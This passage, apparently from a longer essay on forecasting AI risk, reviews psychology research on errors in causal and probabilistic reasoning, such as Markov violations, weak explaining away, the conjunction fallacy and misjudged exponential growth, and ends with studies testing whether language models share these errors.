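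In one graph, histamine had no influence on sonin, and the two rose together only because of the bite. Participants who learned this graph expected high sonin when a doctor had observed high histamine, but much less so when a doctor had raised histamine artificially. In the other graph, the reversed arrow created a causal path from histamine to sonin, and participants who learned that graph expected high sonin in both cases.

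In the graph with no path from histamine to sonin, participants still wrongly expected slightly more sonin when the doctor had raised histamine than when the doctor had lowered it, although neither intervention could affect sonin.

### Counting the same news twice

That small mistake resembles a more common one. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a chip shortage, and each of two AI companies has an 80% chance of launching its next model late if there is a shortage and a 20% chance if there isn't. The companies don't affect each other. If we learn only that the first company is late, the chance that the second is late rises from 50% to 68%, because a shortage has become more likely. But if we already know there is a shortage, the chance is 80% whether or not the first company is late, which is an example of the Markov condition.

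If two effects are connected only by a common cause, and that cause is known to be present, learning whether one effect occurred shouldn't change the probability of the other. People often break this rule by giving the second effect a higher probability when the first is present than when it is absent. Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann found average gaps between these judgments of 6 and 15 percentage points in two conditions of their 2017 experiments. Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie found gaps of 19 and 13 points in two studies from 2016. In a 2013 experiment by Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman, some judgments showed almost no gap and others showed about 20 points. According to *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024), the error occurs no matter how people learn about the network, and it also affects chains in which one event leads to another through a third.

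An expert has little opportunity to make this mistake when filling in a conditional probability table. The second company's table has one row for a shortage and one for no shortage, and it doesn't include the first company. She is more likely to make the mistake when she draws the graph or reads the results. She may want to draw an arrow between the companies because their delays seem connected. Or she may see the network's 80%, remember that the first company is late, and raise the figure by hand, which would count the shortage twice.

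### Explaining away too little

Another error concerns two causes of the same effect. Suppose an AI company withdraws a model. A security breach and an adverse court ruling each had an independent 30% chance of happening. Either would certainly have led to the withdrawal, and nothing else would have. The chance of a withdrawal was 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, so the withdrawal raises the probability of a breach from 30% to 0.3 / 0.51, or 59%.

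If the company then confirms the court ruling, the withdrawal is no longer evidence of a breach, and the probability of a breach falls back to 30%. If the company had instead shown that there was no ruling, the probability of a breach would have risen to 100%.

People usually lower their estimate too little in the first case, and sometimes not at all. Davis and Rehder found the same tendency in a task that didn't ask for probabilities. They taught 120 students at New York University about three variables in economics, sociology or the weather, with explanations such as why low interest rates might reduce trade deficits. Half learned a graph with two causes of one effect, and half learned one with two effects of one cause. Each student then distributed 50 pennies among the eight possible combinations of the variables' values to show how often each would occur.

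In the graph with two causes, the causes were not connected, but they occurred together in the students' pennies more often than they would by chance. Among the pennies where the effect was present, each cause was less common when the other was present, as it should be, but the difference was much smaller than the standard causal model predicted.

For a model of AI risk, this matters most after an incident. Suppose that either a malicious user or a flaw in the AI system could have caused an accident, and investigators confirm that there was a malicious user. An expert who explains away too little will remain too suspicious of the AI system. A Bayesian network with the right probability tables would adjust correctly, which is a good reason not to overrule it just because the adjustment feels large.

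But after one cause is confirmed, it is sometimes right to lower belief in the other only slightly, or not at all. If malicious users seek out flawed systems, finding a malicious user is evidence of a flaw. If an accident requires both a malicious user and a flaw, confirming one gives no reason to doubt the other. Before calling an expert's answer a mistake, the modeller should ask the expert whether the causes are independent and whether each could produce the outcome alone.

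### Forgetting other causes

In the withdrawal example, the analyst reasoned from an effect back to its causes. People seem to think of alternative causes more readily when they reason this way than when they predict an effect. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman tested this in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (2010). For example, they asked mental health practitioners how likely a patient with depression was to be lethargic, and how likely a lethargic patient was to have depression. Each question had a version that ruled out all other causes of lethargy.

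Ruling out other causes should make lethargy less likely in the first question and depression more likely in the second. The table shows the average answers from the three experiments, two of which used students and different subjects.

| Participants and scale | Predicting the effect, other causes possible | Predicting the effect, other causes ruled out | Diagnosing the cause, other causes possible | Diagnosing the cause, other causes ruled out |
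|---|---|---|---|---|
| 265 mental health practitioners, 1–10 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 75 students, 0–100 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| 63 students, 0–100 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

Removing other causes hardly changed people's predictions, but it raised their diagnoses in every experiment. People may predict by imagining how the named cause would work, but have to compare causes when they diagnose. Some participants may also have thought the prediction question was only about lethargy caused by depression. Fernbach and his colleagues considered this unlikely but didn't rule it out.

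To fill in a conditional probability table, an expert predicts effects from causes, and she may leave out any cause that isn't in the table. This complicates the noisy-OR rule. Suppose an incident by itself would lead a government to adopt licensing 40% of the time, and unlisted causes (the leak) would do so 30% of the time. The probability of licensing after an incident is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. An expert who forgets the unlisted causes will say 40%. If the modeller assumes her answer includes them, he will calculate the incident's own strength as 1 − 0.6 / 0.7, or about 14%, rather than 40%.

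He can avoid this by asking her separately how likely licensing is without an incident, then combining the numbers and showing her the total. He could also begin with a diagnostic question, asking her to imagine that a government has adopted licensing and consider what might have led to it. She will then probably think of lobbying or a foreign law before she makes her prediction.

### When supporting evidence lowers a forecast

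Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman reported a related effect in 2011. Weak evidence for a prediction can make people think the prediction is less likely than if they had seen no evidence (Brown University, 2011). In one question, reproduced in the forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, participants estimated how likely it was that hybrid and electric cars would make up at least a fifth of American cars in 2025. Some participants first read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than those who hadn't, although other people who were shown only the credit rated it as evidence for more such cars.

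Neglect of alternatives can explain this. People focus on the tax credit, which is one small cause, and forget fuel prices or better batteries. Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that people focus too much on the evidence in front of them and overlook other facts. But the group asked for quick judgments in all five experiments, so an expert who spends an hour on a question might be less affected.

Another explanation is that people are reasoning sensibly. If someone is trying to persuade you and offers only a weak argument, she probably has no better one. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A judge had to say whether their average length was above or below five inches. One contestant wanted the judge to say "above", the other wanted "below", and each could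 show one stick. If the first contestant shows a six-inch stick, the others are probably no longer than that, and the average may well be below five.

Of the 723 participants, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first. When these participants saw a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average belief in the contestant's claim was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the other 238, the average was 50.1. So the effect depended on what people expected of the source, and it was a sensible inference for those who expected persuasion. Barnett and colleagues don't claim that this rules out the simpler explanation in other settings, and in a forecasting question about cars, no one is obviously trying to persuade the forecaster.

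Both explanations suggest that organisers of expert surveys should be careful with background notes. A note that one country has passed a minor AI safety law could lower forecasts of regulation, either because experts think only about that law or because they assume the organisers found nothing stronger. Asking experts for a first estimate before showing them any evidence would reveal such a shift. Organisers could also explain how they chose the facts, so that experts don't have to guess.

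### The mutation sampler

Davis and Rehder propose a single explanation for the Markov violations and the weak explaining away. In their theory, the mutation sampler, people don't calculate with probabilities. They imagine a few specific cases, changing one detail at a time, and base their answer on how often something happens in those cases. It is a kind of Monte Carlo simulation in the head. In the chip shortage example, it would work like this:

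1. Start with a case in which everything happens (a shortage and two late launches) or nothing does. These cases come to mind easily because they fit all the causal links.
2. Choose one variable at random and imagine it changed, for example by having the second company launch on time.
3. Compare the new case with the old one. If the new case is at least as likely, move to it. If it is less likely, move with a probability equal to the ratio between them. A shortage with two late launches has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%. A shortage in which only the first company is late has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8%. The chance of moving from the first case to the second is therefore 25%.
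4. Count the case you are now in, even if it hasn't changed, and return to step 2.
5. After a few rounds, answer from the counts. To judge whether the second company will be late given a shortage and a late first company, take the cases that fit and see in what share of them the second company is late.

This procedure gives the correct 80% with enough cases, but with only a few, the starting cases carry too much weight. In every starting case, the two launches are either both late or both on time. If we pool the counts from many runs of four cases each, including the starting case, the answer is 90% when the first company is late and 80% when it is on time. This 10-point gap is similar to those in the experiments. The 90% falls to about 85% with runs of ten cases and to about 81% with runs of 32.

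Explaining away is weak for the same reason. When two causes share an effect, the starting cases have either both causes or neither, so the causes seem to occur together more often than they should.

Davis and Rehder compared their theory with the standard causal model on data from 19 experimental conditions with 690 participants. Their theory fitted the average answers better in all 19, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, and in 16 it was also the better fit for more of the individual participants. In the penny task, their theory did better when two causes shared one effect. When one cause had two effects, it fitted more closely, but not by enough to offset the penalty.

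A theory can match people's average answers without predicting how individual answers vary. *Explaining Full Response Distributions in Causal Reasoning Tasks* found that people's answers don't vary in the way the sampler predicts, and proposes that people combine the imagined cases with a prior expectation. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) uses the sampler to predict conditions in which Markov violations should disappear, which is a harder test than fitting existing results.

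If the theory is right, experts make these errors because they consider too few cases, and a computer that goes through all of them will do better. Asking experts to write out cases by hand may not be enough, since the students who laid out cases with pennies made the same errors.

### Causes that the experimenter left out

People who violate the Markov condition may be reasoning correctly about a larger graph than the one they were taught. In the chip shortage example, both companies might buy from the same supplier, which can sometimes protect its customers from a shortage. A late launch at the first company would then suggest that the supplier had failed to protect them, making a late launch at the second more likely too. An expert who raised her estimate for the second company would be right, and the graph would be missing a variable for whether the supplier protected its customers.

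Park and Sloman found that people were less likely to treat two effects of the same cause as independent when the cause seemed to produce both through the same mechanism. That makes sense, because anything that disrupts a shared mechanism will affect both.

Hidden causes probably can't explain all of these errors. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* discusses people who reason as if two causes of the same effect were related. This makes sense for rain and sprinklers, since nobody needs a sprinkler in the rain. But it is hard to think of a reason why a car breaking down would be related to its owner sleeping in, either of which would make the owner late for work. Davis and Rehder also varied the topics and the direction of the relationships in their penny task so that prior beliefs about economics or the weather would tend to cancel out, but the errors remained.

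The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the expert has imagined too few cases, the network's answer is better than hers. If she knows about a missing cause, the graph needs another node, and the modeller would lose information by overruling her. To tell which applies, the elicitor can ask her what connects the two events once their common cause is known. AI specialists know far more about their subject than students know about an invented disease, so I expect missing causes to explain more of the specialists' departures from a graph than of the students', but nobody has measured this.

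### Causal diagrams can make decisions worse

Prior knowledge can also interfere with causal reasoning. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people to advise a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The choices were a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends, or watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause. Some participants also saw a causal diagram of what affects body weight, and others saw the same information as text.

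Without the extra information, 88.8% chose the diet, compared with 82.7% with the text and 80.1% with the diagram. Most of the others chose the walk. This was a single question with one best answer, and the diagram may have made exercise seem more important than it would be at half an hour a week. But Zheng and colleagues found a similar drop, from 89.1% to 77.4%, when they repeated the experiment with new participants.

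The diagram had the opposite effect when the subject was unfamiliar. In an experiment with 582 people, Zheng and colleagues asked how a man with type 2 diabetes should handle dinner with friends. Among participants without diabetes, a causal diagram raised the share of correct answers from about 70% to 87%. Among the 23 participants with type 2 diabetes, the share was 62% without the diagram and 50% with it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

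Confidence followed the same pattern in the repeat experiments. The diagram reduced the share of people who were very confident about the weight question from 83% to 70%. Among people without diabetes, it raised the share who were very confident about the diabetes question from 42% to 69%.

*Causal information changes how we reason* (2025) proposes that on familiar subjects, people combine a diagram with their own experience and their sense of what is practical, and may choose worse when the diagram seems to conflict with their beliefs. It also reports an earlier study in which people made better decisions when shown only the causal paths relevant to the choice, and worse decisions when given extra information.

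Large maps of AI risk have the features that caused trouble in these experiments. Their readers usually have strong views on the subject, and most of the arrows are irrelevant to any one question. The evidence comes from everyday choices with a known best answer, so it may not carry over to specialists estimating probabilities. A cautious elicitor could still keep the full map but show an expert only the variable she is estimating and its direct causes. Before asking for numbers, the elicitor could also ask her to point out any arrow she disagrees with, since an unstated disagreement about the graph would affect her probabilities.

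## How people judge imagined futures

In the previous section's experiments, participants received a causal graph and worked out what followed from it. Forecasters more often have to imagine how events might unfold, then judge how likely an outcome is. Their judgments depend partly on how easily they can imagine the outcome and how it is described.

### The simulation heuristic

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, suggested that people answer many questions about the future by running a mental model of the situation. To judge the chance that American forces will seize the Saudi oilfields, for example, someone might start from today's world and look for a path to that outcome. If she finds one easily, she thinks the outcome is likely. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to a Monte Carlo simulation in which how easily someone can imagine an outcome replaces the number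 of runs that produce it.

They thought that a story's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. If each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, a six-step story has a 26% chance of happening and a twelve-step story has a 7% chance. A reader who judges by the weakest link will find both stories about equally plausible.

Kahneman and Tversky also hypothesised that people favour futures in which dramatic events mark the turning points, and underestimate changes that happen slowly. They expected an outcome with one good story to seem more likely than an outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a plan for controlling an AI system could fail in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance. No single failure looks likely, but the chance of at least one is 64%. Kahneman and Tversky said that research on these hypotheses was lacking.

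In a study of how people imagine a different past, students read about Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. They completed the sentence "If only..." as Mr Jones's family might have. When the story said he had taken an unusual route home, many students imagined him taking his normal one. Nobody wrote that he would have been safe if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. The students also tended to change the behaviour of the person they were thinking about. In a version with more detail about the driver, 68% of those answering as the driver's relatives removed him from the scene, while only 28% of those answering as Mr Jones's relatives mentioned the driver at all.

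Scenario writers may choose turning points in the same way. If so, an author who tells a story from inside an AI company would make the outcome depend on that company's decisions, and might overlook something as ordinary as the price of electricity. This is a guess based on a preliminary study of a road accident, but a modeller can guard against this by varying every quantity in her model, including the ordinary ones.

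Kahneman and Tversky also noticed that questions beginning with "if" are ambiguous. Someone imagining the consequences of a civil war in Saudi Arabia could add the war to today's world and change as little else as possible. Or she could first adjust her picture of the country until a civil war there was unsurprising. The minimal change resembles an intervention in Pearl's sense, while the larger adjustment treats the war as evidence about what led to it. An interviewer can find out which approach an expert is taking by asking her, before she gives a number, to describe the world she imagined.

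### Imagining and explaining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it didn't change how many games they predicted the team would win.

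Explaining an outcome has a similar effect. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later do something specific, such as contribute to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical but considered it more likely after explaining it. In another experiment, people who had explained a theory about society remained more confident in it a week later.

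*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, proposes a reason why explaining or imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. People temporarily assume that the outcome is true and check how well the evidence fits. While they do this, they search less for evidence that would fit other outcomes. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) note that merely naming an outcome can have the same effect.

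A higher estimate isn't always a mistake, because working out how an event could happen may reveal a real route to it. But Carroll chose which candidate his students would imagine, and his choice was no evidence about the election. An author who spends months writing one future is in a similar position. "AI 2027", for example, includes an ending written to fit a good outcome chosen in advance. Scenario authors and players of role-playing games could record their forecasts before they start and, for each later change, ask which new fact or causal link justifies it.

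### When a longer story seems more likely

Adding details to a story can't make it more probable. In July 1982, at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman tested whether forecasters respect this rule. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance of an outcome in 1983, and another estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The researchers asked 245 students similar questions. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates, a kind of average that suits very small probabilities.

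| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Participants | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete suspension of US–Soviet diplomatic relations | Russian invasion of Poland | forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | dramatic rise in oil prices | forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | earthquake in California | students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

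This is the conjunction fallacy, which also appeared in the superforecasters' first answers about extinction. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller for oil because a big drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices. In related problems, adding a motive made a crime seem more likely if the motive explained the crime well, was fairly likely on its own and didn't come to mind at once. Good scenario writers look for details with these qualities.

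Part of the explanation may be that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are together. In the invented licensing example, when there is an incident and no licensing, harm follows 40% of the time. The whole sequence has a probability of 4.8%, less than the 15% chance of harm by any route. But someone thinking of the 40% could easily put the sequence above 15%.

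An experiment about heart attacks supports this explanation. Of 115 students, 58% said that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the age described a different man and so could no longer help explain the heart attack.

Different people answered the two versions of the Poland question, so no forecaster contradicted herself. Mentioning the invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group hadn't considered. If so, the first group's 0.14% may have been too low, rather than the second group's 0.47% too high. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) argue more broadly, in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, that calling the effect a fallacy assumes everyone has the same information, which is unusual in everyday life. This objection is weaker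 for the heart-attack question, where each student saw both statements. Whichever group was wrong about Poland, adding a cause to the question more than tripled the answer, which is a practical problem for anyone running a survey.

A large replication found the conjunction fallacy in its best-known example, the Linda problem, but not in a similar one. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, gave 1,032 people a description of Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 100 people like her, participants thought on average that about 10 would be bank tellers, but a separate group thought that about 19 would be both bank tellers and feminists. For James, a rebellious man from a bohemian family, the average answers were 18 Republicans and 15 people who were both Republicans and artists,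 which showed no sign of the fallacy. The effect therefore depends on the material. The study tested judgements about personality, so it supports the results on forecasts only indirectly.

An analyst can avoid the fallacy by giving each step a probability and multiplying, but she then has to answer the multiple-stage objection that such products come out too low. The same six steps may therefore seem too likely when read as a story and too unlikely when scored one by one. Readers of a published scenario usually see only the detailed version. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the Poland result, points out that people haven't solved the general problem if they can correct themselves when they see both versions side by side.

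### Splitting an outcome into its parts

While splitting a chain into more steps tends to lower the final number, listing alternative routes to an outcome tends to raise it. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Koehler, accounts for this increase by assuming that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Let s(H) be the strength of the evidence that a description H brings to mind, and s(A) the same for the alternative A. The judged probability of H is then

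P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

A person's probability estimate can change when a question describes the same events differently. Suppose "a disaster caused by AI" brings to mind evidence with a strength of 1, and "no disaster" evidence with a strength of 4. The person's estimate of the probability of a disaster is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the question instead lists misuse, accidents and loss of control, each may remind her of something new. If their strengths add up to 1.5, her estimate rises to 1.5/(1.5 + 4), or 27%. If the question mentions only "a disaster" but lists several ways of preventing one, the strength of the evidence for "no disaster" might rise from 4 to 6, and her estimate would fall to 1/(1 + 6), or 14%.

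Doctors also make this mistake when they judge written descriptions of patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Survives the hospital stay but dies within a year | 26% |
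| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Each group also gave a higher figure than the one in the medical literature. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that their own outcome was likely. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The problem therefore arises when a question names one outcome and leaves several alternatives unmentioned.

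A map's author also decides what to leave out. *Fault trees*, a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, tested how omissions affect people's judgments, using diagrams of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed some branches, people should have raised their estimate for "other problems" to include the missing causes. Even car mechanics raised it only about half as much as they should have. People also judged a cause to be more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one.

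A map with five nodes for ways to lose control of AI and one node for "safeguards work" would probably make loss of control seem more likely than a map with one node for losing control and five for ways safeguards could work. A computer can't correct this bias, because it only combines the numbers the experts provide. Whoever draws the map can reduce the bias by dividing both sides in similar detail, as Redelmeier and colleagues recommend, or by showing different versions to different experts, as AI Impacts does with its survey questions.

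More detail can also lower an estimate. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people who see a list of unusual examples can judge the whole category less likely than people who see no examples. A list of far-fetched AI disasters could therefore make an AI disaster of any kind seem less likely.

### Growth, accumulation and delay

People also underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) asked participants to extend an exponentially growing series, shown as numbers or a graph. In some of the tasks, about two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities improved the answers.

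The mistake grows the further ahead people look. Suppose an AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. Someone who expects it to grow by one hour every four months will correctly predict two hours for four months from now. For three years from now, she will predict ten hours, but the correct figure is 512.

More recent work has confirmed the bias. In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to think of the growth in coronavirus cases as linear. Instructions to avoid this mistake reduced the bias and raised their estimates. But such instructions don't help anyone judge how long growth will continue. A forecaster who has learned to expect exponential growth may project it past the point where money, electricity or data runs out.

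Another common mistake is to confuse an amount with the rate at which it changes. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman showed people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a store each minute. Nearly everyone could find the minute when most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest, which was when departures began to exceed arrivals. Many assumed that the number inside would rise and fall with arrivals, or with the gap between arrivals and departures. The mistake persisted with simpler graphs and familiar settings, and among people with strong technical training.

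The same mistake could distort predictions about limits on AI chips. Suppose companies have 10 million chips in use, buy 4 million a year and retire 1 million. If a treaty halves their purchases to 2 million, the total still grows by 1 million a year. Someone who expects computing power to fall as soon as sales do will overestimate how quickly the treaty can reduce it.

Sterman (1989) studied delays with a game in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory that supply beer. Orders and deliveries take weeks to move along the chain. Customer demand rises once, from four cases a week to eight, and stays there. Orders and stock still swung widely, and the players' average costs were about ten times the lowest achievable. Sterman traced this largely to players forgetting about beer they had ordered but not yet received.

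Suppose a government needs 100 more AI inspectors, and training takes two years. It might hire 100 this year, see no improvement while they train, and hire another 100 next year. The simplest way to avoid mistakes about growth, accumulation and delays is to write down the equation and have a computer calculate the result. People still have to choose which quantities and delays to include, but they no longer have to estimate the result in their heads.

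### Finding the gaps in an explanation

Writing a model down can also show people how little they understand. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was stronger for devices and natural phenomena than for facts or the plots of films.

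In the experiments that Koehler reviewed, people became more confident after explaining an event, but here they became less confident after explaining a device. The tasks differ because someone explaining why Carter might win can select the reasons that favour him, whereas someone explaining how a zip works has to account for every part. A person mapping the effects of licensing should therefore explain not only why it would help, but also who inspects a training run, what they can see, and what happens if they refuse permission.

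Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who explained step by step how a political policy would work became less sure that they understood it and less extreme in their views. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021 with about 1,000 participants in total. People again reported less understanding, but their views didn't become more moderate. So an organiser who asks both sides of the AI debate to explain step by step how their predicted outcomes would come about can expect them to find gaps in their understanding, but has little reason to expect them to agree.

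### Considering other outcomes

The most direct way to counter the effect of imagining one outcome is to imagine another. Hirt and Markman asked some people to explain one outcome of an event and others to explain two. Those who explained two were less biased, even when the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first. Thinking of one alternative seemed to prompt them to consider others. But the alternative had to be plausible. A scenario in which AI research stops because everyone loses interest would probably do little to reduce the bias of someone who has just read a story about an AI takeover.

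Asking people for too many alternatives can backfire. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* describes two studies in which participants listed four or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing 12 was hard, and people took the difficulty as a sign that the result had been inevitable. The effect disappeared if they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. These studies were about the past, but someone who runs a forecasting workshop could reasonably ask for three or four alternatives rather than a dozen.

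Paul Schoemaker (1993) argued in *Multiple Scenario Development* that a detailed scenario can counteract overconfidence in the future people already expect, because it makes a neglected future seem more likely than it should. In his experiments, people who worked through several scenarios generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. Wider ranges are an improvement if the original ones were too narrow, as they often are, but they don't show that the scenarios were probable or that the middle of the range was right.

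A forecaster can also start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. The strongest evidence for this comes from a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training made forecasts in the tournaments 6% to 11% more accurate on a standard score. Finding comparable cases was only one part of the training, so the experiment can't show how much base rates contributed. Base rates are also easier to find for elections and wars than for superintelligence. One person may compare advanced AI with past technologies, none of which ended humanity, and another with the arrival of a more capable species. Base rates can't settle which comparison fits, so that question becomes a crux of their disagreement.

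### Which way the errors push AI forecasts

These biases cause different errors in forecasts about AI. If current trends continue, people who underestimate exponential growth will expect powerful AI later than it arrives. People who are drawn to dramatic turning points will give too much weight to a sudden takeover and too little to a gradual loss of influence. People who forget delays may expect new data centres to open, and new safety laws to work, sooner than they will.

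The same bias can raise or lower people's estimates of a risk. An AI system's plan to seize power is a chain of steps, and so is its developers' plan to keep control. If people find well-told plans too convincing, they will overestimate the risk of a takeover just after reading about the AI's plan and underestimate it just after reading about the developers' plan. Estimates of disaster also rise when people see a list of ways it could happen and fall when they see a list of safeguards.

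No single correction, such as doubling or halving every estimate, can therefore fix all of these errors. Most of the experiments also tested students or asked questions that had little in common with AI, and they measured each bias separately. Researchers could measure the combined effect more directly by randomly giving AI forecasters different versions of the same material, such as a story that ends well, one that ends badly, both or neither. The differences between the groups' forecasts would show how much each story had changed them, but researchers would have to wait for the outcomes to learn which group was most accurate.

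## Whether language models can build and fill causal models

People make mistakes when they reason with causal graphs, and specialists' time is expensive, so modellers have begun to give some of the work to language models. AMTAIR uses them to turn an essay into a graph, and SaferAI used experts simulated by language models to fill in most of its cyber-risk models. Building and using a causal model involves proposing the variables and arrows, supplying the probabilities, and working out what follows from them. A language model that does one of these tasks well may do another badly, so it makes sense to test each task separately.

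### The same questions for people and language models

Reasoning within a finished causal graph is the easiest task to test, because psychologists have already tested people on it. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tests four language models on questions that 48 New York University students answered in a 2017 experiment by Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann. In each problem, either of two causes can produce the same effect. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Respondents might then have to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely low interest in religion is in an urbanised society with high mobility.

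CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, contains 10,000 causal questions that include all the necessary probabilities, so each has one correct answer. But solving them takes university-level statistics, which makes CLadder a poor way to compare language models with ordinary reasoners. The 11 questions from 2017 gave no probabilities, so no single answer is right or wrong, but a respondent's answers can be more or less consistent with one another. For each student and language model, the researchers searched for the probabilities that brought a Bayesian network's answers as close as possible to the respondent's, then measured the correlation between the two sets of answers.

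| | Correlation with the best-fitting network | Explaining away | Treating independent causes as related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.78 | weak | yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.89 | stronger than the students | very little |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | strongest | slightly, in the opposite direction |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | none | more than the students |
| Gemini Pro | 0.67 | none | more than the students |

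GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro made both of the common human errors, and to a greater degree than people do. Even when they knew the effect was present, they rated one cause as more likely after learning that the other was present. The mutation sampler, a theory that people make judgments by imagining a few cases, fit these two models' answers much better than the standard causal model did. It fit only slightly better for Claude 3 Opus and no better for GPT-4o.

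Most newer models don't share these errors. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found that 27 of 30 language models explained away, and 24 did so more strongly than people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that most also treated independent causes as independent, though a minority made the same mistake as people. All of these studies used the same small graph, with two causes and one effect, so they provide little evidence about chains, feedback loops or graphs with dozens of variables.

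### Recalled facts and invented variables

A language model can answer a causal question correctly without any causal reasoning. Suppose a prompt states that smoking causes tar deposits and that tar deposits cause cancer, then asks whether preventing smoking would reduce cancer. Many texts about smoking contain the answer, so a model could reply correctly without using either link.

The 2017 experiment guarded against this by reversing some of the relationships, so that some students read that urbanisation causes low mobility. The language models still seemed to rely on outside knowledge more than the students did. In the fitted networks, the strengths of the two causes differed by 0.12 for the average student and by at least 0.45 for the language models, on a scale from −3 to 3.

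For a stricter test in their 2026 study, Dettki, Wu and Rehder replaced the variables' familiar names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". In other versions they added irrelevant text, such as a sentence about sociology in a problem about the weather. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of reasoning hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was much less steady when it had to answer immediately, but improved when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Across many models, irrelevant text weakened explaining away, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

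Recalled facts can't explain good answers about random strings, so at least some models can follow a graph they have just been given. The researchers had no human answers for these versions, so it isn't clear whether people would have done as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned most consistently, now has successors.

Experts should use everything they know when filling in a probability table, but calculating the consequences of a finished graph should rely only on what is in the graph. If a modeller asks a language model to do both in one answer, she can't easily tell how much of the answer comes from outside knowledge and how much from calculation. She could ask the question twice, once with the real names and once with invented ones. If the answers differ, outside knowledge has probably affected the one with real names.

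### Causes that the question leaves out

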